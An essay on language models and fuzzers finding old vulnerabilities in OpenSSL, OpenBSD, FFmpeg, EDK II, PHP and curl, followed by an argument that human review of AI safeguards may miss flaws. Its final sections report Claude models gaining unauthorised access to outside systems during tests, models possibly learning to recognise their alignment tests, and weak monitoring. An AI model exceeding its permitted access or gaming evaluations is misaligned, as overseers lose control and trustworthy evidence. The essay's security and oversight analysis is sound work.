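### An old OpenSSL flaw and a new harness

In November 2024 Google reported 26 vulnerabilities it had found with harnesses written or improved by language models. All were in projects that OSS-Fuzz had already tested for hundreds of thousands of hours. The best known is CVE-2024-9143 in OpenSSL, which Google thinks had probably been there for two decades.

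Some forms of elliptic-curve encryption use arithmetic that depends on a chosen polynomial. A valid polynomial has a constant term of 1, since otherwise it would be divisible by *x*. OpenSSL's low-level functions also accepted polynomials without a constant term and could then read or write outside an array. Google believes that none of the existing human-written harnesses could have found this flaw.

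The flaw posed little danger, although Google presented the find as a milestone. OpenSSL (2024) rated its severity Low. Every relevant protocol that its developers knew of either restricted users to standard curves or encoded the polynomial in a way that could not represent the harmful values. The flaw matters mainly because it survived the intensive search of OpenSSL that followed Heartbleed.

An ordinary fuzzer found this flaw after the language model wrote a harness that called functions the other harnesses had not tested in this way. The model did not spot the flaw by reading the code. The same work added more than 370,000 lines of coverage across 272 projects. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434.

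Another of the 26 flaws was in cJSON, a small library for reading JSON data. A person had already written a harness for the affected function, but one generated by a model found a new out-of-bounds read in it. Google's general explanation for such cases is that running a line of code does not test it under every condition. The same function may behave differently with other flags or settings, and a harness that always uses the same ones will miss those differences.

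### The choices behind a coverage figure

Many flaws survive because no fuzzer reaches the code that contains them. In December 2024, a researcher at GitHub found 29 new vulnerabilities in the video software GStreamer, which had been on OSS-Fuzz for seven years. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports that GStreamer had only two fuzzers, which covered about 19% of its code. By comparison, OpenSSL had 139 fuzzers, and the fuzzers for the compression library bzip2 covered 93% of its code.

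Developers may not notice gaps in fuzzing coverage because they treat joining OSS-Fuzz as a finished task. In some projects, the fuzzers no longer compile. The untested code can also be in a third-party library. The PDF library Poppler had 16 fuzzers and about 60% coverage, but the OSS-Fuzz setup left out a library for the old DjVu format that came with Evince, a document viewer that uses Poppler. A critical flaw in the DjVu library could let an attacker take over an Ubuntu machine if its user opened a malicious file.

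People's ideas of what is dangerous also influence which code they fuzz. Researchers who test media software usually concentrate on the code that reads files, because hostile data enters there, and give less attention to the code that writes them. Researchers were still finding new vulnerabilities in Exiv2, a library for image metadata, after it had been on OSS-Fuzz for more than three years. GitHub's researcher attributes this to neglect of the code that writes files, although websites often run such code automatically when they convert images or make thumbnails.

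*An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling and colleagues, 2025) examined 433 projects on OSS-Fuzz and found that average coverage fell only slightly as harnesses aged, provided they still compiled. However, fuzzing found one bug for every 14,474 changed lines of code in projects with less than 35% coverage, compared with one for every 3,985 in the others. Better-covered projects might differ in other ways, but when a new harness raised a project's coverage by at least 5%, a burst of bug reports usually followed, which suggests that the low-coverage projects had more bugs to find.

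Fuzzing can also miss flaws when coverage is high, because coverage does not record every state a program can be in. GitHub's researcher illustrates this with a small web server that divides by 4,312 minus a number sent by the visitor. If the visitor sends 4,312, the program divides by zero and crashes. The fuzzer ran that function 1,910 times without trying 4,312. Every run took the same path, so coverage did not prompt the fuzzer to vary the number. Fuzzers had likewise already covered the code containing the libwebp flaw and an old FFmpeg flaw that a language model later found by reading the code.

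Fuzzers can record more, such as the order of recent steps or the range of values a variable has taken. But if a fuzzer recorded everything, almost every input would look new, and it would have too many to work through. Somebody therefore has to decide which variables to track, and GitHub's researcher writes that this choice depends mostly on experience.

Fuzzers miss other flaws because they limit the size of each input and how long it can run. One flaw in libxml2 needs an input of more than two gigabytes, while AFL normally limits inputs to one megabyte. Another, in Poppler, appears only after a counter has gone up 2³² times, which took 12 hours in a demonstration, while fuzzers usually cut off each run in well under a second. These limits are sensible, because a fuzzer that spent 12 hours on each input would test almost nothing.

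An error can also occur during a run without anything detecting it, as with the original Shellshock flaw. The NSS, libwebp, OpenSSL and cJSON flaws were all memory errors that ASan could detect, so none of them escaped for this reason. That is partly because people often find such flaws by writing a new harness but keeping the same oracle, which mostly reveals more flaws of the kinds the oracle already detects.

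Harnesses are programs too, and they contain mistakes that reviewers miss. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, used a language model to check 586 harnesses on OSS-Fuzz. Experienced developers had written them, others had reviewed them, and Google had run them for years. The check cost about $720 and found faults in 53 harnesses. The projects' maintainers had confirmed 45 of these when the paper appeared.

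One faulty OpenSSL harness called the library's functions in the wrong order. After Sheng and colleagues corrected it, the fuzzer found a buffer over-read that had existed for more than 25 years in OpenSSL's code for the old DES cipher. According to FuzzingBrain, the research team's website, the code used a number without checking it, and the flaw's severity is Low.

### Harnesses written by language models

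Much code had no fuzzing harness, partly because writing one used to take time and skill. Language models now do much of this work. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) studied three such systems on 29 OSS-Fuzz projects and used the results to build a better one, which found 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 11 projects.

Sheng and colleagues compared their system's harnesses with 100 good ones written by people. When testing the same functions, both sets covered an average of 17.7% of the lines. The runs lasted ten minutes and used no seeds, so they show that the system's harnesses were about as good at the start, but not whether they would find as much in a year. The system's harnesses cost $1.65 each.

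Choosing what to test is a separate skill, which the researchers scored by how often the model agreed with people. In 40 cases, they gave the model only a description of a program feature and asked it to pick the function to fuzz. In 35 of them, its selection included the function the human author had chosen. This is a reasonable test of competence, but a model that chooses as people do may also neglect the same code.

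Models have found flaws in well-tested software. In two weeks, Sheng's team generated 472 harnesses for 58 libraries connected with the Chromium browser and reported 30 vulnerabilities. One confirmed flaw was a crash in the part of libwebp that assembles image files rather than reading them.

Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes a model that had more freedom. The security company, working with OpenAI, asked it to find a certain class of bug in zlib, a very widely used compression library, without telling it to use fuzzing. The model chose to write harnesses for about a dozen entry points rather than read code that had already been so thoroughly reviewed. It also compiled zlib with unusual settings to reach code that the standard version leaves out.

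The existing OSS-Fuzz harness for zlib passed random data to the functions that read and write compressed files. The model's most successful harness also simulated the operating system being temporarily unable to accept more data. This put zlib into legitimate states that random data alone could not produce, and the model found bugs in those states. Trail of Bits had not yet published the bugs because the maintainers were still preparing fixes, so outsiders could not judge how serious they were. The company estimates that a skilled researcher would have needed weeks to build the same setup, and warns that attackers can now do it with equally little effort.

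People still set the goal and decided what counted as a finding. Trail of Bits considers strict rules for this essential, because a harness that misuses a library can crash it even if the library has no flaw. Early on, the model produced a real crash in zlib that would almost never happen in normal use, and correctly set it aside.

Poorly made harnesses leave maintainers to work out which crashes are real bugs. In one earlier system, about 94% of the crashes came from harnesses misusing the library. Sheng and colleagues' system checks each harness before use and examines every crash. In a trial on 23 projects, it traced 44 of 81 crashes to its own harnesses and discarded those crashes. Of the 42 reports the team eventually sent from that trial, maintainers had accepted 29 and rejected 2, and 11 were still pending.

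The team reports a false-alarm rate of under 5% overall, but the rate was higher for its 30 Chromium reports. According to FuzzingBrain, maintainers had accepted 16 of them and rejected 3, so about 16% of the reports they had judged were false alarms. When the researchers asked the maintainers of 50 OSS-Fuzz projects about working together, 58% never replied and 10% refused. Those who had concerns mostly feared another flood of false reports.

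## Old flaws found by language models reading source code

Since 2024, and especially in 2026, language models have found old flaws by reading source code, predicting where it might fail and running the program to check. Models also write harnesses for ordinary fuzzers, but in this method the model identifies the suspect code by reading it. This is closer to the line-by-line audit in which Neel Mehta found Heartbleed than to AFL, which runs without any information about what the code is supposed to do.

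### One file for each agent

The AI company Anthropic published its procedure in April 2026, when it announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe these steps:

1. The model rates every file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that parses raw data from the internet gets a 5.
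2. Starting with the highest ratings, the researchers give each file to a separate agent, a copy of the model that can run commands. The agent works in an isolated container with the source code and the running program. Its instructions amount to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program."
3. The agent reads the code, forms a suspicion and runs the program to test it. It can add debugging code or use a debugger, and it repeats this as often as it likes.
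4. It reports either that it found no bug or that it found one, with an attack that demonstrates the bug and steps to reproduce it.
5. A final agent reads each report and judges whether the bug is "real and interesting", which removes faults that would affect hardly anyone.

In almost all cases, nobody steered the agents after the first prompt.

The experiments on human reviewers support some of these choices. Reviewers whom Braz and colleagues asked to look for security flaws found four to five times as many as those not asked, and every agent is asked to look for them. A group also gains most from extra members when they look in different places. Anthropic gave each agent its own file so that hundreds of agents would not report the same bug.

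A language model can describe a convincing flaw that doesn't exist. AddressSanitizer (ASan) can usually show whether a reported memory error is real, because an input that makes ASan stop the program proves the error exists. When researchers used Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, to search Firefox, they sent the browser's developers 112 bugs, all of them real. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because such errors are easy to check.

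Reading source code can also find flaws that ASan would not detect. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public list of flaws that its models have found in open-source software, and about a quarter of the CVE records on it in early November were for flaws other than memory errors. One of these let anyone become an administrator of the chat server Rocket.Chat. Another let an attacker forge certificates that the encryption library wolfSSL would accept for any site. A fuzzer that watched only for crashes would not have reported either flaw.

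Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects. The model caused 595 crashes at the two lowest of five severity levels, and it took full control of the program's execution on ten fully patched targets. Opus 4.6 had caused one crash at the third level and none above it.

### A number both below 11 and above 20

The oldest flaw in Anthropic's April account was in OpenBSD's code for TCP, the protocol that delivers most internet data. TCP numbers the bytes it sends so that the receiver can confirm what has arrived. An extension called selective acknowledgement, or SACK, lets a receiver that has bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20 report both ranges, so the sender needs to resend only 11 to 14. OpenBSD added SACK in 1998.

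The sender keeps a list of such gaps, called holes in the code. In this example the list has one entry, 11 to 14. OpenBSD deletes any hole that a new acknowledgement covers. If the acknowledged range starts above the highest byte confirmed so far, OpenBSD also adds a new hole at the end of the list.

Before doing this, OpenBSD checked that the acknowledged range ended within the data it had sent, but not that it started there. The omission is usually harmless, since acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10.

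The list code had a second fault. If one acknowledgement deleted the only hole and also added a new one, the list had no entry left to attach the new hole to, so OpenBSD would write to address zero and crash. This combination looks impossible, because the range would have to start both at or below 11 to delete the hole and above 20 to add one.

But the comparisons could give the wrong answer. TCP sequence numbers have 32 bits and return to zero after reaching their maximum, so OpenBSD compared two of them by subtracting one from the other and checking whether the result was negative. It stored the result as a signed 32-bit number, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647, so a slightly larger difference became negative.

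Suppose an attacker acknowledges a range that starts at 2,147,483,666. Subtracting 11 gives 2,147,483,655, which overflows to a negative number, so OpenBSD treats the start as below 11. Subtracting the start from 20 gives −2,147,483,646, so OpenBSD also treats the start as above 20. It deletes the hole, tries to add another and crashes. An attacker could repeatedly crash any OpenBSD machine that responded over TCP.

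To find the flaw, a reader has to combine the missing check, the empty list and the faulty comparison, none of which is harmful alone. Finding it by random testing would also have been difficult, because in this example at most ten of the 4.3 billion possible starting numbers satisfy both conditions, although that count grows with the distance between the hole and the highest confirmed byte.

The flaw is less damning than OpenBSD's reputation for careful auditing makes it sound. The extensive audit that Ozment and Schechter mention took place before version 2.2 came out in late 1997, so the auditors could not have seen code that developers added in 1998. It is unknown how many people have read that code closely since then.

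Anthropic made about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD for less than $20,000 in total, which found the SACK flaw and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the SACK flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The average of up to $20 a run is a fairer measure of the cost. At that average, a year of OpenSSL's donations before Heartbleed would have paid for roughly a hundred runs.

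### Slice number 65,535

FFmpeg, which decodes video for nearly every major online service, is among the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. Its decoder for the H.264 format works on blocks of 16 by 16 pixels called macroblocks, which each frame groups into slices. To smooth a macroblock's edges, the decoder sometimes reads the neighboring macroblock, but only if both belong to the same slice, so it keeps a table with the slice number for every macroblock position.

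Each entry in the table has 16 bits, so it can hold numbers up to 65,535. FFmpeg first fills the table with that number to mark every position as not yet assigned to a slice. The counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits, and FFmpeg sets no upper limit on it. Real video uses only a few slices per frame, so the counter normally stays far below 65,535.

An attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices, which FFmpeg numbers from 0 to 65,535. When the decoder works on the last slice and looks up a neighbouring macroblock that doesn't exist, it finds the marker 65,535, which is also the slice's own number. It then treats the missing macroblock as real and writes outside the memory it reserved.

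The marker dates from 2003, when FFmpeg's developers added the H.264 decoder, and it became dangerous in 2010, when they reorganised the code. The signature flaw in NSS also became exploitable only when developers reorganised old code. To catch either flaw, someone reviewing the reorganisation would have had to question an old assumption in code that seemed settled.

Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the problem, according to MacStories' *Claude Mythos Preview Will Only Secure Part of the Internet*. Even if each run were an independent test, the rule of three would only put the failure rate below about one in 1.7 million. A rate that low would not prevent an attack, because an attacker can build the harmful frame deliberately.

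Coverage feedback did little to help the fuzzers, because decoding slice 65,535 runs much the same code as decoding slice 10. AFL counts repeats only roughly and treats every number from 128 upwards as the same, so adding more slices past that point did not register as new coverage. A valid frame that reaches slice 65,535 also needs at least 65,536 macroblocks, or 16.8 million pixels, about twice as many as a 4K television shows, and people usually fuzz with small files because they run faster.

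Carlini and colleagues write that every fuzzer and every human reviewer since 2010 had missed this weakness. The same is true of any flaw that survives, and it doesn't show how many people had read these lines. The flaw was also of modest severity, since it lets an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place, and the researchers thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, which cost about $10,000 in total, also found other important flaws.

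### A copying loop in server firmware

Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware*, published on 30 November 2026, describes a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware. This firmware starts a machine before its operating system loads. EDK II's developers rated the flaw, CVE-2026-97631, 9.5 out of 10 for severity.

A server can load its operating system over a network instead of from its own disk. While doing so, it may receive ICMP error messages, and EDK II copied each one into a 504-byte field. A message could arrive in several fragments, and *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) describes two mistakes in the loop that copied them.

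If a message was too long, the loop copied the excess instead of the part that fitted. For a single fragment of 1,400 bytes, it should have copied 504 bytes but copied 1,400 − 504 = 896, which is 392 more than the field could hold. After each fragment, the loop also moved its position forward by the total length so far instead of the length of the latest fragment. Four fragments of 100 bytes would go to positions 0, 100, 300 and 600, so the last would land outside the field even though the 400-byte message was short enough to fit.

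The loop dated from April 2008. Early reports called the flaw 16 years old because they counted from November 2010, when the same code was added to the part of EDK II that handles IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system. Since 2008, maintainers had revised the code four times, security auditors had reviewed it, and fuzzing projects had targeted it. Researchers had also recently searched nearby code, disclosing nine flaws in the same package's IPv6 code in January 2024.

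This history makes EDK II a stronger example than Heartbleed of reviewers missing a flaw, because the only people known to have read the Heartbleed code before Mehta were its author and one reviewer. Still, an auditor reviewing a package may spend very little time on one loop, and a fuzzer would find this flaw only if someone made it send oversized error messages during a network boot. The package also had no designated maintainer after mid-2023, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026).

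Google's firmware security team found the flaw in May 2026 with a system built on its Gemini models. Before an engineer sees a report, the system cross-checks suspected flaws, removes duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. An unreleased Anthropic model found the same flaw in early September from the code alone, without crash reports or testing tools. It checked what would happen if an error message were abnormally large, which is the kind of check a reviewer has to make wherever code copies data.

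Faisal says the two discoveries came within weeks of each other, but The Hacker News gives dates about four months apart. The overlap is less surprising than Heartbleed's double discovery, since both companies were using similar tools to search important code. Anthropic concludes that others with such tools could have found the flaw too.

An attacker would have to reach the machine over the network during the seconds or minutes it takes to start up. Crashing it would then be easy, but running code would require knowing the exact firmware version. Google's researchers ran code this way in a laboratory and loaded an unsigned operating system even though Secure Boot, which is meant to prevent this, was on.

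### A PHP flaw that its maintainers already knew

Two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind nearly 70% of websites, let an attacker take control of a web server without a password. In October 2026 the flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, led governments to warn companies to update at once or consider taking their sites offline. Wikipedia temporarily shut down some of its services. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports that researchers found the flaws partly with an OpenAI model.

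According to OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), one flaw corrupts memory when PHP runs out of memory, and the other makes PHP use memory it has already freed. The affected versions start with 5.4.0, released in 2012, so Sabin's statement that the flaws had existed for decades may be an exaggeration.

Calif's *php2shell* (2026) credits the discovery jointly to the security companies Calif and Wiz and to OpenAI. The general idea dates back to at least 2004, when the PHP specialist Stefan Esser found a way to attack PHP remotely through its memory limit. He thought his attack code was too dangerous to publish. Ryan A.'s *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP* (2026), which reports an earlier find, announces that Esser joined Calif that year and describes the company's approach as pairing frontier models with human expertise. Some of the credit for the PHP finds therefore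 belongs to people who knew where PHP tended to break.

The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, acknowledged that it had found one of the two flaws in 2024, before any model did. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that PHP's developers could not agree on a fix and that the work stalled for months. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) also reports that a small team of maintainers knew of the issue.

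People can know about a bug without knowing that strangers can use it to take over a server. Wiz's researchers said that demonstrating an attack required "an exceptionally complex chain of steps", which may help explain why a repair did not seem urgent in 2024. If so, the model's main contribution may have been to show how dangerous a known fault was, much as Michal Zalewski's fuzzing settled the argument over the first Bash patch.

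According to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, OpenAI emphasised that AI had found the flaws before attackers did. But details leaked before the official fix came out on 21 October. OffSeq's decoy servers received a suspicious request about sixteen hours before the fix. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes Amazon as saying it recorded an attempted attack on 17 October.

### Eighteen flaws in one release of curl

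On 11 May 2026 Daniel Stenberg, the founder and lead developer of curl, reported that the language model Mythos had found one vulnerability in curl. Curl transfers data for software on more than 30 billion devices, and security researchers had searched it many times. Anyone who considered Mythos the best available model for finding flaws in source code might have concluded that curl had few left.

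Stenberg's post prompted many further searches for flaws in curl. Six weeks later curl released version 8.21.0, which fixed 18 CVEs, more than any earlier release. AISLE (2026), which sells an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, found six. The next most successful AI company found three, while researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found one each. AISLE uses these figures to advertise its system, but they show at least that one capable model had missed many flaws that others then found.

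The oldest of the 18 flaws had been in curl since March 2001. To save time, curl can reuse an open connection to a server. The flaw was that it could do so even after a program had switched to a different identity certificate, so the new request was sent under the old identity. This doesn't cause a crash, so a fuzzer would not have reported it without a special check for this kind of error.

The teams that searched curl after May probably differed in their prompts, tools and effort as well as their models, so the results aren't a ranking of the models. But no single team found most of the flaws, which was also true of the individual security professionals who searched a university network.

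### Ability or hours

Language models may have found these flaws because they notice things that human experts can't, or because nobody had paid experts to look hard enough. The EDK II loop suggests the second explanation, since a competent C programmer who worked through it with a few example lengths would probably have seen both mistakes. In PHP, people had already found one of the faults but hadn't agreed on how to fix it.

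Limited ability may better explain why the OpenBSD flaw went unnoticed, since it takes skill to see how the three faults fit together. But Anthropic also made a thousand attempts, and many attempts can make up for limited ability. If a single run had a 1% chance of noticing a flaw, 300 independent runs would have a 95% chance. The real gain is smaller because runs of the same model share its blind spots, but few human auditors could read the same file even ten times with fresh attention.

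*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, by Bruce Schneier and David Lie (Schneier on Security), notes that AISLE reproduced many of Anthropic's published finds with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. That suggests the finds did not require exceptional ability. But AISLE was looking for flaws that Anthropic had already described, so Zalewski's warning about rediscovering a known bug also applies. The six flaws AISLE found in curl are more persuasive evidence because nobody had published them beforehand.

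A fair comparison would give specialists and models the same unfamiliar code, the same instructions and similar budgets, and count the flaws each missed. None of these cases involved such a comparison. Companies publish the flaws their models find, but nobody can list the ones the models overlooked. On the present evidence, lack of time explains more of these cases than lack of ability.

### Reports waiting for people

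Cheap searching has moved the shortage of hours to the people who check reports and repair code. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce suspected flaws before it reports them, although it sends some directly to maintainers without that check. Anthropic published these totals for its models' finds over the preceding year:

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Suspected by the models | 37,966 |
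| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms had examined about one suspected flaw in six. Of the 6,009 they confirmed, only 1,862 had reached maintainers. Anthropic describes human checking as the step that limits the process. Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the reported flaws, though some reports were only days old.

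In April, Schneier and Lie complained that Anthropic did not say how often its model wrongly flagged correct code. The November totals partly fill that gap, since the firms judged 94% of the reviewed findings to be real. But the company prioritizes the most serious findings, so the 31,590 unreviewed ones may contain a higher share of mistakes. The 94% also includes bugs already reported by others and bugs the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because no attacker could normally reach the code.

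Even an accurate report takes up a maintainer's time, because somebody has to understand the flaw, write or check a patch, make sure it doesn't break anything and prepare a release. Models can do part of this work. Anthropic's model wrote a patch and tests for the EDK II flaw, and AISLE's system generated the repairs for three of the curl flaws. People still checked the EDK II patch, and the project's developers refined it before accepting it.

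Some organisations have started to share the work of handling these flaws. The Linux Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation set up Akrites in 2026 to coordinate reports of flaws found by AI, and it handled the EDK II disclosure. After PHP2Shell, the PHP Foundation asked the companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security work.

A patch also protects nobody until people install it. EDK II's developers accepted the patch on 15 October, but each hardware maker has to build it into its own firmware, test it and distribute it. Data centre operators then have to restart servers they try to keep running constantly. Anthropic expects the patch to take months to reach the machines that need it.

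## What the record implies for human review of AI safeguards

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to keep an AI system from causing harm. Examples include filters on dangerous requests, monitoring, isolation from the internet, and training a model to behave safely. Companies decide whether these measures are good enough largely by having experts examine them, and the history of software flaws is a reason to doubt such judgments. The argument has four steps:

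1. Experts missed severe flaws in important code, some of them for decades.
2. Automated search found many such flaws cheaply once somebody had set it up well.
3. People also judge AI safeguards largely by expert review.
4. A safeguard that has passed review may therefore still have flaws that a capable search would find.

This conclusion is modest because it gives no probability. Showing that a reviewed safeguard probably has a severe flaw would require knowing how often its reviewers miss one, and nobody has measured that rate even for specialists auditing ordinary software libraries.

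### Rare failures that somebody is looking for

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long argued that AI developers need the habits of good security engineers. He explains why in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue. One example is a program that receives one kilobyte of input at a time. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, only about one input in 10²³⁰⁰ is harmful. At a billion random inputs a second, the program would not fail before the end of the universe, but someone who understands it may be able to work out a harmful input directly.

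Yudkowsky thinks the important part is the "optimization", meaning that something is selecting for the rare cases in which the system fails. This could be a human attacker or an AI system that, while searching for ways to reach a goal, finds the few cases its developers overlooked. He therefore wants developers to avoid building a system whose search would hurt them if it succeeded. The FFmpeg flaw, which heavy fuzzing never triggered, is an example of such a rare case.

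In *Schneier's Law*, Bruce Schneier recalls his original point that people at every level of skill can devise a cipher they can't break themselves. Charles Babbage had complained in 1864 that everyone who dabbled in ciphers was convinced they could invent an unbreakable one. Schneier's complaint is that designers treat their own failure to break a system as evidence that nobody else can. An AI company that attacks its own safeguards and finds no way through has the same kind of evidence, although the evidence is better if the testers have a record of breaking other systems.

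Fixing each failure as it appears doesn't solve the problem. Schneier (1999), in *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, imagines an engineer whose first three bridges collapse after a day, three days and two weeks. The fourth has stood for a month, and Schneier asks whether anyone should believe it is safe. Bash was in a similar position after its first two official patches.

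Schneier's law is an argument against trusting designers, not against expert review, since his remedy is years of analysis by the best cryptographers available. But AI safeguards rarely get years of analysis, because companies replace their models so quickly. The safeguards are also new. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the sequel to Yudkowsky's dialogue, the security expert distinguishes simple systems, whose builders can look up established defences, from systems so novel that their builders have to invent their own.

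### Is machine learning like computer security?

The alignment researcher Quintin Pope thinks software security is a poor guide to AI safety. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope (2023) points out that neural networks tolerate changes that would ruin most software. Swapping two neighbouring layers of a network does little damage, whereas swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually produces nonsense. Researchers can add together the changes from training on separate tasks and get a model that is good at several of them. Larger models also tend to be more robust, while larger programs are usually harder to secure.

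These are good reasons not to assume that a network will break as easily as a program. But most of them concern changes that were not chosen to cause harm. Yudkowsky's imaginary program is also extremely reliable on random inputs, yet it fails when someone chooses an input that breaks it.

Pope also argues that a defence stopping 99% of new attacks soon stops almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But he considers a training method that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time to be very close to a full solution, because the training process does not adapt to defeat it.

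The 99% in the second case is a share of training runs, not of inputs, and would be very hard to verify. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 300 independent training runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1%. No company trains 300 frontier models by the same method, and a developer that did would also need a reliable way to tell whether each model had good values.

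Pope limits his claim to training an AI to have good values. He accepts that some users will look for inputs that make a released model misbehave, and that a badly misaligned AI, one pursuing aims its developers did not intend, would be an adversary. He denies only that this possibility makes today's training research adversarial. One critic replied in the Alignment Forum discussion under *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that training is a search through possible programs, so researchers have to reason about what it might find. The two agreed that training does not try to trick anyone and that a misaligned AI might, but disagreed about how likely training is to produce one.

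That disagreement matters less for filters, monitoring and isolation than for training. Filters already face hostile users, and companies monitor and isolate their models partly in case training has gone wrong. If training has gone wrong, the safeguards face an adversary by Pope's own account. His objection is therefore strong against treating every question about AI as a security problem, but weak against step 4 of the argument.

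Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares relies on parables and analogies instead of evidence. They have a stake in the dispute, since they were answering people who say their work will destroy the world, but their complaint also applies to the analogy between software and AI safeguards. We can't use studies of C code to work out how many flaws an AI filter has, but they are a reason to measure how well its reviewers perform.

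### Little-read code and a tool for defenders

The software cases weaken step 1, because few experts seem to have read the code behind Heartbleed, Shellshock or Stagefright before the flaws were found. Better evidence comes from code that people did check carefully, such as the first Bash patch, Joshua Drake's faulty fix for Stagefright, and the EDK II loop that survived security audits.

This objection is reassuring about AI safeguards only if they get more attention than OpenSSL did. Outsiders assumed that security researchers had read OpenSSL thoroughly, and they could wrongly assume the same of a safeguard because its developer employs well-known experts. The useful questions are who examined that safeguard, for how long, and with what access.

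Another objection is that automated search helped defenders. With OSS-Fuzz, developers could often fix a new mistake before an attacker found it. AI companies have a further advantage when a model runs only on their own servers, because they can replace a faulty filter for everyone at once, which phone makers could not do with Stagefright.

Defenders benefit from automated searching only if they search before attackers do and can repair what they find. Attackers used a flaw in libwebp before its developers knew about it, and PHP's maintainers knew of one fault for two years without fixing it. The history of fuzzing therefore supports searching AI safeguards for flaws early rather than assuming that an unsearched safeguard is sound.

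### Software safeguards and trained behaviour

Many AI safeguards are ordinary software, so the evidence from code review applies to them directly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content.

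Trained behaviour has no equivalent of a crash. A model that gives a harmful answer or hides what it is doing runs just as smoothly as one that behaves well, so somebody has to decide what counts as failure and recognise it. There is also no single line to repair, so developers have to train the model further and then check whether its behaviour has really changed. Unlike a program being fuzzed, a model can learn to recognise its tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the companies' alignment tests.

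### An outside review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and companies' claims about them, has reviewed several of Anthropic's safety assessments, including the *Risk Report* published in August 2026. The report's section on misalignment supports its conclusion with eight claims. Two of these are that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour, and still unknown to Anthropic, is "very unlikely". The safeguards the report describes include monitoring, isolated test environments and human review of code changes.

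Anthropic gives four grounds for calling such misalignment "very unlikely": its experience with earlier models, its experience with training deliberately designed to go wrong, the particular training it used, and its tests of the finished models. Each ground alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify a stronger conclusion, but only to the extent that they would not all fail for the same reason. The same limit applies to a team of code reviewers who share the same blind spots.

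Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during that process.

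Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

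The review is therefore a poor reason to trust the safeguards, even though Jurkovic and colleagues agree that the risk was low. If safety depends mainly on what models can't yet do, more capable models will need a new safety argument. The review is a better reason to value outside reviewers, because they criticised a company that could have stopped them from publishing. METR had also disagreed with Anthropic before. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), about the February edition, states that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

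Someone reading a company's risk report can spot a weak argument or missing evidence, but not a faulty setting that the company itself doesn't know about. If the company wrongly believed that its test machines were isolated, it would describe them that way, and a careful reader would have no reason to object. The nearest equivalent in software would be reviewing a project's description of its code without reading or running the code.

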